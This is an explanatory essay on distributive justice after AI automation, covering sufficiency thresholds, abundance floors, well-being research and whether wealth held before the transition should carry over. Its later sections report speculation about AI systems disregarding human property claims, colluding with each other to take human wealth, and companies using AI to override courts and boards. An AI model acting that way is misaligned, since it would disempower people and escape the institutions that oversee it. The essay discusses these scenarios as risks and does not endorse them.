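Limitarianism is the view that nobody should have too much. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who named it, argued in *Having Too Much* (2017) that people should not have more resources than they need to flourish fully, mainly because surplus wealth could meet urgent needs and can buy political influence. With a ceiling of, say, 10,000, World A passes and Worlds B and C fail, C by a wider margin.

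If an income of 100 covers everyone's urgent needs, then no one in World B needs the owner's surplus, and Robeyns can object to it only on grounds of power. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether sufficientarians should also be limitarians. A sufficientarian who accepts only the positive thesis can be both. One who also accepts the negative thesis, that distribution above the threshold does not matter, seems to have no grounds for a ceiling.

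| Standard | Ranking, best first | Does World B pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | C, B, A | Yes, but C is better |
| Sum of logarithms | B, C, A | Yes, as an improvement on A |
| Sufficiency, with the line at 100 | B and A (or a tie), then C | Yes |
| Equality alone | A, B, C | No |
| Moderate egalitarianism | B, A, and usually C last | Yes, but its inequality is still bad |
| Difference principle | B, A, C | Only if no workable alternative gives the nine more than 150 |
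| Limitarianism, with a ceiling of 10,000 | A, then B, then C | No |

### The levelling-down objection

The most common argument against valuing equality for its own sake concerns cases where equality benefits nobody. Suppose a fault destroys most of the owner's machines in World B and the owner's income falls to 150. Nobody else gains or loses anything.

1. According to egalitarians, inequality is bad in itself, apart from its effects.
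2. If so, removing inequality makes the world better in at least one respect, however it happens.
3. The fault removes all inequality from World B.
4. Egalitarians must therefore say that the fault made the world better in one respect.
5. But the fault was worse for one person and better for no one, and a change like that cannot make the world better in any respect.

If the last step is right, inequality is not bad in itself.

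Egalitarians cannot answer the objection by saying that they would never break the machines themselves, or that the loss outweighs the gain. Parfit points out that the objection denies there is any gain at all. Parfit (2012) makes the same point about moderate egalitarians. Their overall verdicts look sensible, but a moral theory can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

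Temkin accepts step 4 and rejects step 5. He says that if half the people in a world were blind, blinding everyone else would make that world better in one respect, because it is unfair that only some are blind. He does not think anyone should do it, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

Temkin's case against step 5 rests on two main examples. In one, a generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people, so using everything up makes no particular child worse off, and it makes the parents better off. Most people still think using everything up is the worse choice. In the other, the most evil murderers have a better afterlife than saints. Temkin thinks this is bad because it is unjust, even if it is worse for nobody. If he is right about either case, an outcome can be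 worse without being worse for anyone.

In response, Crisp narrows the principle. His version does not apply to choices that affect who will exist, and it sets aside what people deserve, so neither example counts against it. It still applies to the broken machines in World B. Temkin's reply, *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), directly challenges this narrower principle.

Temkin also uses the argument against prioritarians, drawing on work by Ingmar Persson. Prioritarians think an outcome is better if a given benefit goes to a badly off person rather than a well-off one, even though the badly off person gains no more than the other would have. So they too believe that something besides the size of people's benefits makes outcomes better. They avoid the levelling-down objection itself, because they see nothing good in the broken machines, but they cannot defend step 5 by claiming that only benefits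 to people count.

The remaining disagreement is about whether unfairness can be bad when it is bad for no one. Crisp suspects that our sense of this kind of unfairness developed from envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's situations. That might explain the intuition, but it does not show that the intuition is mistaken. Crisp presents the explanation only as a hypothesis that casts some doubt on the intuition.

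Even if the objection succeeds, it does little to defend concentrated AI wealth, because it concerns cases in which nobody else can have what the rich lose. If others can have some of the owner's million, prioritarians, Rawlsians and egalitarians all have reasons to transfer it. Anyone defending the owner then has to show that the transfer would do more harm than good, or that the owner is entitled to keep the money.

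### Where to draw the line

A different problem for sufficientarians is that their verdicts depend on where they set the threshold for having enough. If it is 90, everyone has enough in all three worlds, and a sufficientarian who breaks ties by total income will choose World C. If it is 120, everyone has enough only in World B. If it is 200, none of the three worlds meets the standard.

A low threshold for "enough" makes it easy to excuse vast fortunes while other people can barely meet their needs, but a high one might take up all of society's resources. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that even an ordinary threshold would take up everything if benefits above it count for nothing whenever someone is below it. Rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent will always leave some people below the threshold, so society would have to spend all its spare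 resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody could have anything above the minimum.

This reverses the usual picture of sufficientarianism as the view that lets the rich keep their money. The negative thesis applies only once everyone has enough, and among eight billion people somebody will probably always fall short. AI could increase the shortfall by making expensive treatments possible for conditions that nobody can treat today. A strict sufficientarian would then have to support paying for those treatments before leaving anything for the owners.

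It is also unclear why crossing the threshold should matter so much. If the aim is to get as many people as possible to a threshold of 100, then raising one person from 99 to 100 is better than raising another from 10 to 98. Crisp avoids this by giving more weight to people further below the threshold, but he still gives anyone just below it absolute priority over everyone just above it, except when the benefits are trivial. Knight finds standard sufficientarianism excessive in four respects: the size of benefits, the number of people who receive them, responsibility and desert, and distribution above the threshold. He suggests weighing sufficiency against other considerations instead of always putting it first.

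*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker view without the jump, in which the extra weight on helping people shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the threshold. The exact position of the threshold then matters less, but the view protects people much less. From World B to World C, the nine people lose 540 in total and the owner gains 1,000,000. If benefits are proportional to income, a modest extra weight on losses below 100 will not stop C from ranking first. Measuring benefits by the logarithm of income puts B first again, but C still ranks above A. To rule out World C firmly, sufficientarians need either the sudden jump or a very steep priority below the threshold.

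The line might also have to move as technology makes more possible. Crisp suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. If AI medicine later offered two hundred healthy years to people who could pay, then under a fixed line someone who died at eighty would have no complaint based on sufficiency. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa proposes a fixed threshold based on Crisp's view and a moving one based on fairness between people.

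The effect of a moving threshold depends on what it is tied to. At 60% of the median income, the line would be 90 in World B and 54 in World C, so everyone would pass in both worlds even though nine people in C had become poorer. At 60% of the average income, the line in World B would be about 60,000, and nine people would fail because the tenth has so much. A median-based line can fall when ordinary people lose out, and an average-based line comes close to requiring equality. A sufficientarian can avoid both problems by setting a fixed standard for what people must be able to do, such as take part in ordinary social life. The income needed to meet that standard would then rise if those activities came to require new technology.

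### Better than today, or the best available

Whether a transition passes also depends on what we compare it with. In the earlier example, world output rises tenfold, 95% of it goes to a few thousand owners, and the rest is shared equally. The poorest half of the world's adults would gain and most other people would lose, including nearly all of the richest tenth, whose incomes would fall by about 90%.

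With the World Inequality Report's figures, the sum of logarithms still rises slightly, by about as much as it would if everyone's income rose by 7%. The gain for the poorest half outweighs everyone else's losses, and the owners hardly affect the result because there are so few of them. The true improvement on this measure would be larger, since the calculation ignores today's inequality within each group. A prioritarian could therefore prefer this transition to none, even though half the world would be poorer. A sufficientarian would ask whether about €7,000 a year, half of today's average, is enough. A limitarian would reject the outcome because of the owners' fortunes.

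If the owners took 94% of the same output instead of 95%, everyone else's income would rise by a fifth. Prioritarians and defenders of the difference principle would both want that change, and further changes like it, unless they reduced output enough to cancel the gain. Sufficientarians who accept the negative thesis would stop asking for more once everyone had enough.

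## If everyone is guaranteed abundance, does extreme inequality still matter?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz considers a future in which everyone can make $10 million a year and the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page own galaxies. Patel objects to such a future, but Mowshowitz calls it "perfectly okay" so long as politics is stable and people can enjoy their money in peace. He would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now, and for himself and his loved ones never to age or die, even if other people owned galaxies.

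### Why it might not matter

One reason extreme inequality might not matter is that people with very large fortunes run out of ways to use them. Mowshowitz compares a man who has a million dollars and a nice apartment with a man who has the Andromeda galaxy, and wonders what the second man would do with it. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that if AI can do every job, it can provide everyone with food, clothing and services. He doubts that it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met".

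Wealth can also be more unequal than the way people live. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his fortune in Meta shares. Tom Holden, one of the critics Mowshowitz cites, concludes that we should care about inequality in consumption and tax consumption, since a tax on capital would reduce investment. Mowshowitz isn't sure the distinction between consumption and investment holds for fortunes this large, because much of what the very rich call investment is spending on what they like.

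If everyone has plenty, the remaining complaint may be envy. Thompson accepts that people judge their lives by comparison. In the small Wisconsin town where he grew up, his first flight, at about ten, gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. Children now see private jets on Instagram. But he doesn't think jealousy can justify "authoritarian capital controls". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds that money is only one kind of status, and that Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have other kinds. Taking galaxies away from their owners would also be levelling down if it helped nobody.

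Abundance would bring problems of its own. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world that has solved its practical problems and asks what would still give people's lives purpose. He mostly assumes abundance and good government in order to reach that question, so the book is not a defence of extreme inequality.

### What a floor would cost

A floor of $100,000 a year for each of 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion a year. That is about seven times world output if output is $117 trillion, or about eight times Patel's round figure of $100 trillion. Output would reach seven times today's level in about seven and a half years if it grew by 30% a year, and in about 66 years if it grew by 3%.

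At that point the floor would use up everything the world produced, leaving nothing to build the many new machines that growth of 30% a year presumably requires. The floor becomes easy to afford only later, as its share of output falls.

| World output, as a multiple of today's $117 trillion | Share of output the floor would take | Years to get there at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 7.4 |
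| 10 | 70% | 8.8 |
| 70 | 10% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 7% | 17.6 |
| 700 | 1% | 25.0 |

In the opening case with hundredfold growth, a few thousand owners take 95% of output. Paying for this floor would reduce their share to 93%. If 5,600 owners split that equally, each would still receive about $1.9 trillion a year, or 19 million times the floor. With only tenfold growth, the owners would keep 30% of output after paying for the floor.

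Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten is much lower. He writes that after hundredfold growth, $25,000 in the stock market would have become $2.5 million, and redistributing 1% of all wealth could keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If settling the solar system made the economy grow a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. He expects this much redistribution because Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. But his target is also lower, since staying as well off as today means about $14,000 a year for the average person in the world.

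Even if the world can afford to guarantee abundance, people may not agree to pay for it. The poorest half of the world's adults now receive 8% of world income, so another 8% would double their income, but the richer half has not offered to provide it. Today's welfare states also developed among people who worked, paid taxes and could strike. Mowshowitz agrees with an observer who thinks public support for a generous welfare state is shrinking. He hopes that real abundance would reverse this, but only up to a point.

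### Goods that stay scarce

However many houses machines build, they can't make more of the best coastline. Trammell and Patel suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Suppose that beach has a hundred plots, which go to the highest bidders. If everyone's income then rises a hundredfold, the same people will buy the same plots at a hundred times the price. Economists call such things positional goods because whether someone can have them depends on how they rank against other people.

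Missing out on the best beach is a small loss, but ordinary land could become scarce too. According to Trammell and Patel, the price of a median American house would now buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but they think land could become far more valuable if we started filling the world with solar panels and robot factories. People living on the guaranteed minimum would then have to compete for living space with firms that could earn more from the same land. If rent rose from $20,000 to $80,000 a year, someone with a guaranteed minimum of $100,000 would have $20,000 left for everything else instead of $80,000. A government could prevent this without reducing anyone's fortune, either by defining the minimum in goods, such as a home of a certain size, or by reserving land for housing.

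Medicine may be easier to share. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague, but still die from rationed medication, homelessness and untreated illness. It predicts a milder form of this after AGI. But a drug is usually cheap to copy once discovered, so a guaranteed minimum that included treatment could close much of this gap at little cost to the rich.

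Human attention will stay scarce as long as people prefer human doctors, teachers and performers. The rich could outbid everyone else for the best of them. But the same preference would also let people living on the guaranteed minimum sell their own attention.

Status is harder to supply, because someone always has to rank last. It may also become harder to change once nobody can rise by taking a job or founding a company. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that equally good AI investment advisers would then make all fortunes grow at the same rate. People would therefore keep the economic rank they had when AI took over. Alexander's point that there are many kinds of status partly answers this, because someone at the bottom of one ranking can be near the top of another.

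### How income and rank affect well-being

In 2008 the newspaper the *Sacramento Bee* opened a website where anyone could look up a California state employee's pay. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, used it to test whether people mind being paid less than their colleagues. They emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all employees at those campuses a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 20% to nearly 50%. About four-fifths of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department or pay unit.

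Among people who earned less than the median for their unit and type of job, those who got the email were less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to plan to look for a new job. People above the median were no more satisfied than before. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter, and a person's rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

Card and colleagues describe a worker's satisfaction, apart from individual differences in taste, as

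u(w) + v(w − m)

where w is the worker's own pay and m is the pay of the colleagues they compare themselves with. The first term is the value of the pay itself, and the second is the feeling that comes from the comparison. The email changed what people knew about m and left w alone. If workers had cared only about their own prospects, those at the bottom should have welcomed the news, because well-paid colleagues are a sign that they might earn more later. They reacted in the opposite way. Only about 30 in every 100 people visited the site because of the email, so the effect on those who looked was probably about three times the average that the survey measured.

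The experiment measured satisfaction with work, and only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, but it is still good evidence that people care about rank. Employees mostly looked up the people around them, so a few thousand distant trillionaires might bother them less than a slightly richer neighbour. Thompson similarly guesses that it would help if the rich left to explore other galaxies, because they would be out of sight. A floor would not stop neighbours from comparing themselves with each other.

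Income also seems to matter apart from any sudden news about colleagues. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (Killingsworth, 2021) analysed more than a million reports from Americans about how they felt at the time. Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Kahneman and Deaton had found in 2010 that happiness stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. To resolve the conflict, *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the 2021 data and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication, that group gains nothing more from income above $100,000. People in the middle keep gaining at the same rate, and the happiest gain faster.

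A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each doubling of income goes with the same rise in well-being. This supports part of the abundance argument, because the money needed to double the income of one owner who has $1.9 trillion a year could double the incomes of 19 million people on the floor. But the argument also depends on extra income ceasing to matter at some point, and for most people in the study it still mattered at $100,000. The floor is less than three doublings above today's average income, and the owner is 24 doublings above the floor. If the line continued that far, the owner's lead over the floor would add more than eight times as much well-being as the rise from today's average to the floor.

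No data exist for that level of abundance. Newser's *$75K Yearly Income Where Happiness Plateaus?* reports that the 2023 analysis covered 33,391 working adults, few of whom had household incomes above $500,000. The study also compared people within one economy, where those with higher incomes usually have higher rank too, so it can't show how much happier people would be if the floor raised everyone's income together. All of the participants also had jobs, which few people would have under full automation.

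Mowshowitz relies on a different kind of study, which compares more equal places with less equal ones. Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 such studies, covering over 11 million people, and found that living in a more unequal area does not affect people's well-being or mental health (LIVES Centre, *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health*). *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) had already reached the same conclusion for the United States, using surveys of more than 13,000 people in about 1,000 combinations of county and year.

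Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* quotes some important qualifications to the larger study. Sommet and colleagues rated 80% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, though they were more certain of the null results than of the negative ones. Inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, which suggests that a high minimum standard of living might remove the harm, as the abundance argument predicts. But no country on record has a Gini coefficient close to the opening case's, so these studies provide little evidence about inequality that extreme.

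A commenter on *Dos Capital* thinks Mowshowitz is looking at the wrong outcome. The commenter argues that he should look at whether very unequal societies stay stable enough to keep their property rights and democracy, and that surveys of individual happiness can't settle this.

### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Some philosophers object to inequality because of how it affects relations between people. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society of equals, and should worry less about compensating people for bad luck. Her ideal is a form of *relational equality*, in which nobody can dominate anyone else, whatever their incomes. Martin O'Neill's *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008) likewise objects to inequality because it can produce domination, servility and a loss of self-respect. T.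 M. Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) distinguishes several objections, including that great wealth can give some people unacceptable control over the lives of others.

A person can be comfortable and still be dominated. Suppose one family pays everyone in a town $100,000 a year and has never missed a payment. If the family can stop paying anyone it likes, a journalist has a reason to avoid challenging it, and so does anyone thinking of running for mayor, even if the family never threatens anybody. Raising the payment to $10 million would make this worse in one way, because people would have more to lose.

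People can resist this kind of pressure today partly because employers and governments need their work. Imas told Patel that if people could no longer earn a living and depended on a cheque, they would be "at the mercy of the elected official for basic needs". Mowshowitz accepts much of this, and writes that once people without capital have no leverage, supporting them is charity, even when a government does it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten warns that most of the underclass may have to pass a "final manmade filter" for who is good enough.

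Defenders of abundance can reply that the problem in the town is the family's discretion over the payments, and that the law could remove it. If courts enforced the payments and nobody could single out a recipient, the journalist could write what she liked, however rich the family was. Pensioners already live on state payments without having to please any particular official. This is a good reply as long as the wealthy can't change the law.

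### Money turned into political control

Trammell and Patel think concentrated ownership of capital in general would also concentrate political and military power. They contrast this with carrot farming, where two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's crop, which adds very little to inequality and gives no one military power.

Mowshowitz quotes what he calls "the good counter argument" to his own view, which comes from the investor Paul Graham. Graham says that people who dislike inequality reasonably fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. He used to reply that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets. He thinks this is still true of most of them, but says he can no longer claim it of all.

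If each of the 5,600 owners spent 1% of their income on politics, each would spend $19 billion a year. To match one owner, 19 million people living on the guaranteed minimum would have to give 1% of their income. Raising the minimum would not change this very much. A minimum of $1 million would take 70% of output after hundredfold growth and still leave each owner with over 600,000 times the income of any other person.

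A defender of extreme inequality could propose limiting what money can do rather than limiting fortunes. Laws can cap political donations, punish bribery and prevent the wealthy from buying up the press. But legislators have to pass these laws, and officials have to enforce them against people who could offer any of them a fortune. The larger the fortunes, the harder it is to believe that these limits would hold for centuries. Separately, AI might help someone seize power without bribing anyone.

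### Resources beyond Earth

The claim that wealth runs out of uses is weakest for people whose aims have no natural limit. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* responds to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to the post, people in the scenario's epilogue can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and the wealthy end up in control.

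The post argues that inequality would affect more than luxuries. People soon get tired of extra floor space in a mansion, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, which could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. Someone with one galaxy would therefore die roughly a thousand times sooner because of how wealth happened to be divided when AGI arrived. The post acknowledges that even this person would live an extremely long time, and it gives at least a 95% probability that the real future will turn out worse than this scenario.

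The argument needs a further premise about fairness. Suppose each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, and someone who owned a thousand galaxies would use them all to live longer. The galaxies would then produce the same total value whether that person had them all or a thousand people had one each, so anyone who cares only about the total would be indifferent. Prioritarians would object to the unequal division, as would egalitarians who think it unfair for an accident of timing to determine who lives longest. A sufficientarian might say that a billion years is enough.

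Space could also make the political problem worse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could use it to grab unowned resources in the solar system. Those resources include about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and whoever took them could outgrow and dominate everyone else, even if everyone on Earth were guaranteed abundance.

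In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the team says the epilogue was an attempt to sketch concrete solutions. He thinks people should mostly leave such questions to AI systems, if those systems become good enough at philosophy.

### What "guaranteed" could mean

A voluntary pledge is the weakest guarantee of abundance. Alexander, writing playfully in Astral Codex Ten, says "you'll be fine" even if oligarchs take over, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. A tenth of such a fortune might pay for a great deal. But the pledge doesn't give any particular person a right to the money, because the donor chooses who receives it and can change his mind.

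People can enforce a legal entitlement in court. Imas points out that a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, could create an income floor on the day it became law. But a later government could repeal it, and by then people might be unable to support themselves by working. Constitutional protection could make repeal harder, and so could a large majority of voters who depended on the payments, if elections still decided who governed.

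Imas prefers ownership in this respect. Under *universal basic capital*, everyone would receive shares and own them like any other shareholder. It would be slow to help someone who lost their job this year, because shares take time to produce returns. Choosing which shares to hand out is also a problem. Patel asks what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its business. A broad fund would reduce that risk.

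People can also lose what they own by selling it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* therefore proposes that people should not be allowed to sell, mortgage or lease out their share of space. American law already places similar limits on Social Security benefits and most pension rights. However, a ban on sales would also stop people from moving their wealth out of a failing asset. A second proposal is to hand out only the resources within the first thousand light-years now and leave everything further out for later rounds.

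The state could also take the shares. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines that the private shareholders of the arms maker Raytheon are gone and its board consists of generals and members of Congress. The AI that runs the company obeys the new board and goes back to building missiles. Human workers could at least have refused to cooperate with the new owners. *On owning galaxies* goes further and shares Yudkowsky's doubt that property rights would survive at all.

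Shares still have one advantage over a yearly payment. A government can end a payment by no longer sending it, but to end ownership it has to take the shares from people who already have them. The owners can challenge that in court, which protects them only if the people who control the machines obey the courts.

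## Should wealth held before the transition decide who owns the economy after it?

Suppose Ana has no savings, Ben has $100,000 in an index fund that owns small stakes in many companies, and the founder of an AI company has $50 billion. If the transition makes every asset a thousand times as valuable, Ben will have $100 million and the founder will have $50 trillion, still 500,000 times as much as Ben. Ana will still have nothing, and under full automation she won't be able to earn a wage.

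A thousandfold rise takes about 26 years at 30% a year, or about 72 years at 10%, and neither Ben nor the founder has to work during that time.

*Pre-transition claims* are shares, land, savings and other property that people hold before AI does most of the work. If everyone honours these claims in full, people's places in the new economy will depend on what they owned when the old one ended. Suppose Ana had $100,000 but spent it on her mother's care the year before the boom. She would start the new economy with less than someone who had kept the same amount.

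### How owners came by their property

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly when nobody owned it, or received from a willing owner, no matter how much anyone else has. By this argument, Ben and the founder can keep everything. Ben bought his fund with his wages, and the founder sold shares to investors who wanted them. If nobody stole or cheated along the way, then on his view the rise in value wrongs no one, and taking it away would be unjust to the owners.

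Real fortunes often have a messier history. Nozick thought past thefts and conquests should be repaired, and conceded that this might temporarily require a bigger state than the minimal one he defended. So his theory protects a fortune only if its history is clean, which is hard to show for land that someone's ancestors took by force. Some people also think AI companies owe a debt for the human knowledge their systems learned from.

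Nozick took his account of first ownership from John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke thought that people who mix their labour with something unowned make it theirs, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Nozick relaxed this proviso, so that taking something is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned. In his example, every water hole in a desert dries up except one, and its owner may not charge whatever he likes for the water, even though he didn't cause the other holes to dry up.

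Ana is in a similar position. Other people already own nearly all the good land, but until now she could live by selling her labour. Full automation ends that, through no fault of the landowners. If she has neither wages nor land to farm, private property leaves her worse off than if nobody owned the land, so even under Nozick's theory she has a claim on the owners.

The founder could answer with another of Nozick's examples, a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it. Sick people are no worse off than if he had never invented it. This is a reasonable defence of owning an AI system, but it doesn't cover the land and minerals that the system needs.

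Even so, Ana's claim under Nozick's version is small. Nozick compares her position with life in a world without private property, which would be very poor, so a modest guaranteed floor would be enough. The founder could still have 500,000 times as much as Ben. Locke's own wording seems to require more, since a floor doesn't leave Ana "as good" a chance to own things as Ben had.

### Luck, expectations and risk

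About 99.9% of Ben's $100 million is growth that he didn't cause and probably didn't foresee. If he expected 7% a year for 30 years, he was counting on about $760,000. A government could honour that expectation and still tax away more than $99 million.

A few people expect much more. The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, spent years telling people at San Francisco parties that he wanted to buy galaxies. He may turn out to be right, but no law promised him a galaxy, so his expectation gives him little claim against anyone else.

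Ben's better argument is that owning a share has always meant owning whatever it turns out to be worth. If his fund had collapsed, nobody would have paid him back. If the public takes the gains but leaves him to bear any losses, he gets a worse deal than the one he accepted.

This justifies some reward for risk, but not an unlimited one. If a start-up has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding, an investor who gets back 100 times their stake if it succeeds will double their money on average. Astral Codex Ten notes that OpenAI used to limit its investors to a hundredfold return, and any further profit went to a non-profit. So some investors will fund a very risky AI company without a claim on all its future profits. But the post also quotes one of them describing talk of removing the limit. The industry as a whole might also have raised less money if every company had set such a limit.

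Incentives also depend on when the government acts. Taking the profits from machines that already exist can't undo the decision to build them, but investors who expect the government to do so will invest less beforehand. A government that wants both the machines and a share of the profits should therefore announce its rules early.

Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation there will be no need to encourage hard work and entrepreneurship by letting people keep most of what they earn. The founder's talents would therefore no longer be a reason to leave him the $50 trillion. But they accept that taxing capital would still discourage saving, and they expect this to do more damage than it does today, because growth would come from building more machines and a lower saving rate would slow it. Subsidising saving by the poor could make up part of the loss.

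Another objection to honouring old claims is that people who come later can't work their way in. Trammell and Patel say a family that spent its fortune would almost never recover, since nobody could earn it back. Astral Codex Ten describes saving as a possible way in. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year, and investments briefly grow about a thousandfold a year. If Ana invests half of her first payment, she has $25 million at the start of the second year, a quarter of what Ben has in the main example.

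That helps Ana only if someone gives her the $50,000, and it helps only people who are alive at the time. Someone born a thousand years later would get the same yearly payment, but Ana's investments would have been growing all along. The post suggests that this gap between generations could become more interesting than the gap between today's rich and poor.

### What a government might take next

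A government that can cancel the founder's $50 trillion can also cancel Ben's $100 million. This is more worrying after full automation, when people can no longer strike and may have little besides property to protect them. Trammell and Patel are less worried. They say the public regards income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a government could perhaps equalise that income drastically without making other personal rights less secure.

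That is a guess about public opinion, and the method of redistribution probably matters as much. If a parliament passes a tax years in advance and applies it to everyone above some level of wealth, courts can check whether officials are following it. A decree that strips particular people of their shares sets a much more dangerous precedent.

Ana has no property for a court to protect, so fear of the government is also a reason to give her some. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare widespread ownership of capital to gun ownership, which the American Founders thought would protect both owners and their neighbours from oppression. Their most extreme option is to give each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that can shut it down. Citizens could then turn off part of the economy, as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this would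 be immensely risky if done badly, and offer it mainly to show how far control could go.

### Would anyone honour the claims?

Even if Ben and the founder deserve to keep their wealth, they might not be able to. Rudolf Laine, whose essay Astral Codex Ten was answering, however, expects capital to matter more than ever after AGI. Today, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because they have to find talented people and persuade them to help. Jeff Bezos started his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and had more money for most of Blue Origin's history, but SpaceX is far ahead. If an AI system were as good as a star engineer, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy. The founder's $50 trillion would then buy results directly, and Ana would have nothing to bargain with.

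Laine's argument explains why capital would be worth having, but the people who own it before the transition might not keep it. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. Communist and colonial governments have shown how much the value of that right depends on who holds power. The essay also warns about forecasts that rely on many assumptions of this kind. If ten assumptions each have a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. That calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the assumptions as independent, whereas a state that keeps control of its AI systems is also more likely to keep its courts.

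The people who control AI after the transition might ignore the claims of those who held wealth before it. *On owning galaxies* asks whether a chief executive with a superintelligent AI that obeyed him would step down because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had more power and took it. The post adds that a truly benevolent AI might not respect old claims either, since it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

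Scott Alexander replied in the comments that AI systems may follow the kind of instructions given to a good remote worker, such as serving users well and obeying national law, rather than being disloyal or saintly. An executive who wanted to replace those instructions with loyalty to himself would need his safety staff's help, and could go to prison if anyone reported him. Money would then survive, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Another commenter answered that a whole company might turn on the rest of the world more easily than one executive could turn on his company. In that case the founder might keep his fortune while Ben lost his.

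Ben could also lose out without anyone breaking a law. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that landed aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and most of the growth came from new firms. An index fund mostly holds companies that are already large, so it could similarly miss much of the growth. If Ben's fund grew only tenfold while the founder's company grew a thousandfold, Ben would have $1 million and the founder would have 50 million times as much.

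Commenters disagreed about how well old wealth has lasted. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others pointed to counterexamples: the French royal family, the Qing dynasty, and the far larger number of noble families who lived off their land before industrialization. Looking only at the families who kept their titles and wealth would make old claims seem safer than they were.

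Some people think the way to protect human property is to let AI systems own property too. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and would avoid stealing from humans because theft would undermine it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that, under today's law, humans and AI systems are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The paper argues that if AI systems could make contracts, own things and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that benefit both.

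*Dos Capital* argues that this probably wouldn't protect humans for long. AI systems could agree to respect each other's property and take ours, as people have often done to groups that had wealth but little power. If they outinvested humans without stealing anything, as Mowshowitz expects, Ben would keep his $100 million but have almost no influence.

### Comparing the rules

Suppose the claims survive and governments can still change the rules. To compare the options, assume that the world's 5.6 billion adults have an average wealth of $100,000, the same as Ben's, so that the average after the transition is $100 million.

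| Rule | Ana | Ben | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full continuation | $0 | $100 million | $50 trillion |
| Returns capped at 100 times, with the rest shared equally | $90 million | $100 million | $5 trillion |
| Ceiling of $1 billion on this founder's fortune, with the rest shared equally | $8,900 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| One-time equal grant of 10% of all shares | $10 million | $100 million | $45 trillion |
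| 90% inheritance tax above $100 million | $0 until someone dies | $100 million | $50 trillion, then $5 trillion for his heirs |
| Equal shares of space, if space is worth 1,000 times as much as Earth | $100 billion | $100.1 billion | $50.1 trillion |

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, comes closest to defending full continuation. According to *Dos Capital*, he replied to Patel that open markets are far better than redistribution. Even Mowshowitz, who doesn't mind extreme fortunes, considers this a terrible answer, because low prices don't help someone with no income. To keep people like Ana from starving, he would impose a very small tax, which would leave the founder's lead almost unchanged.

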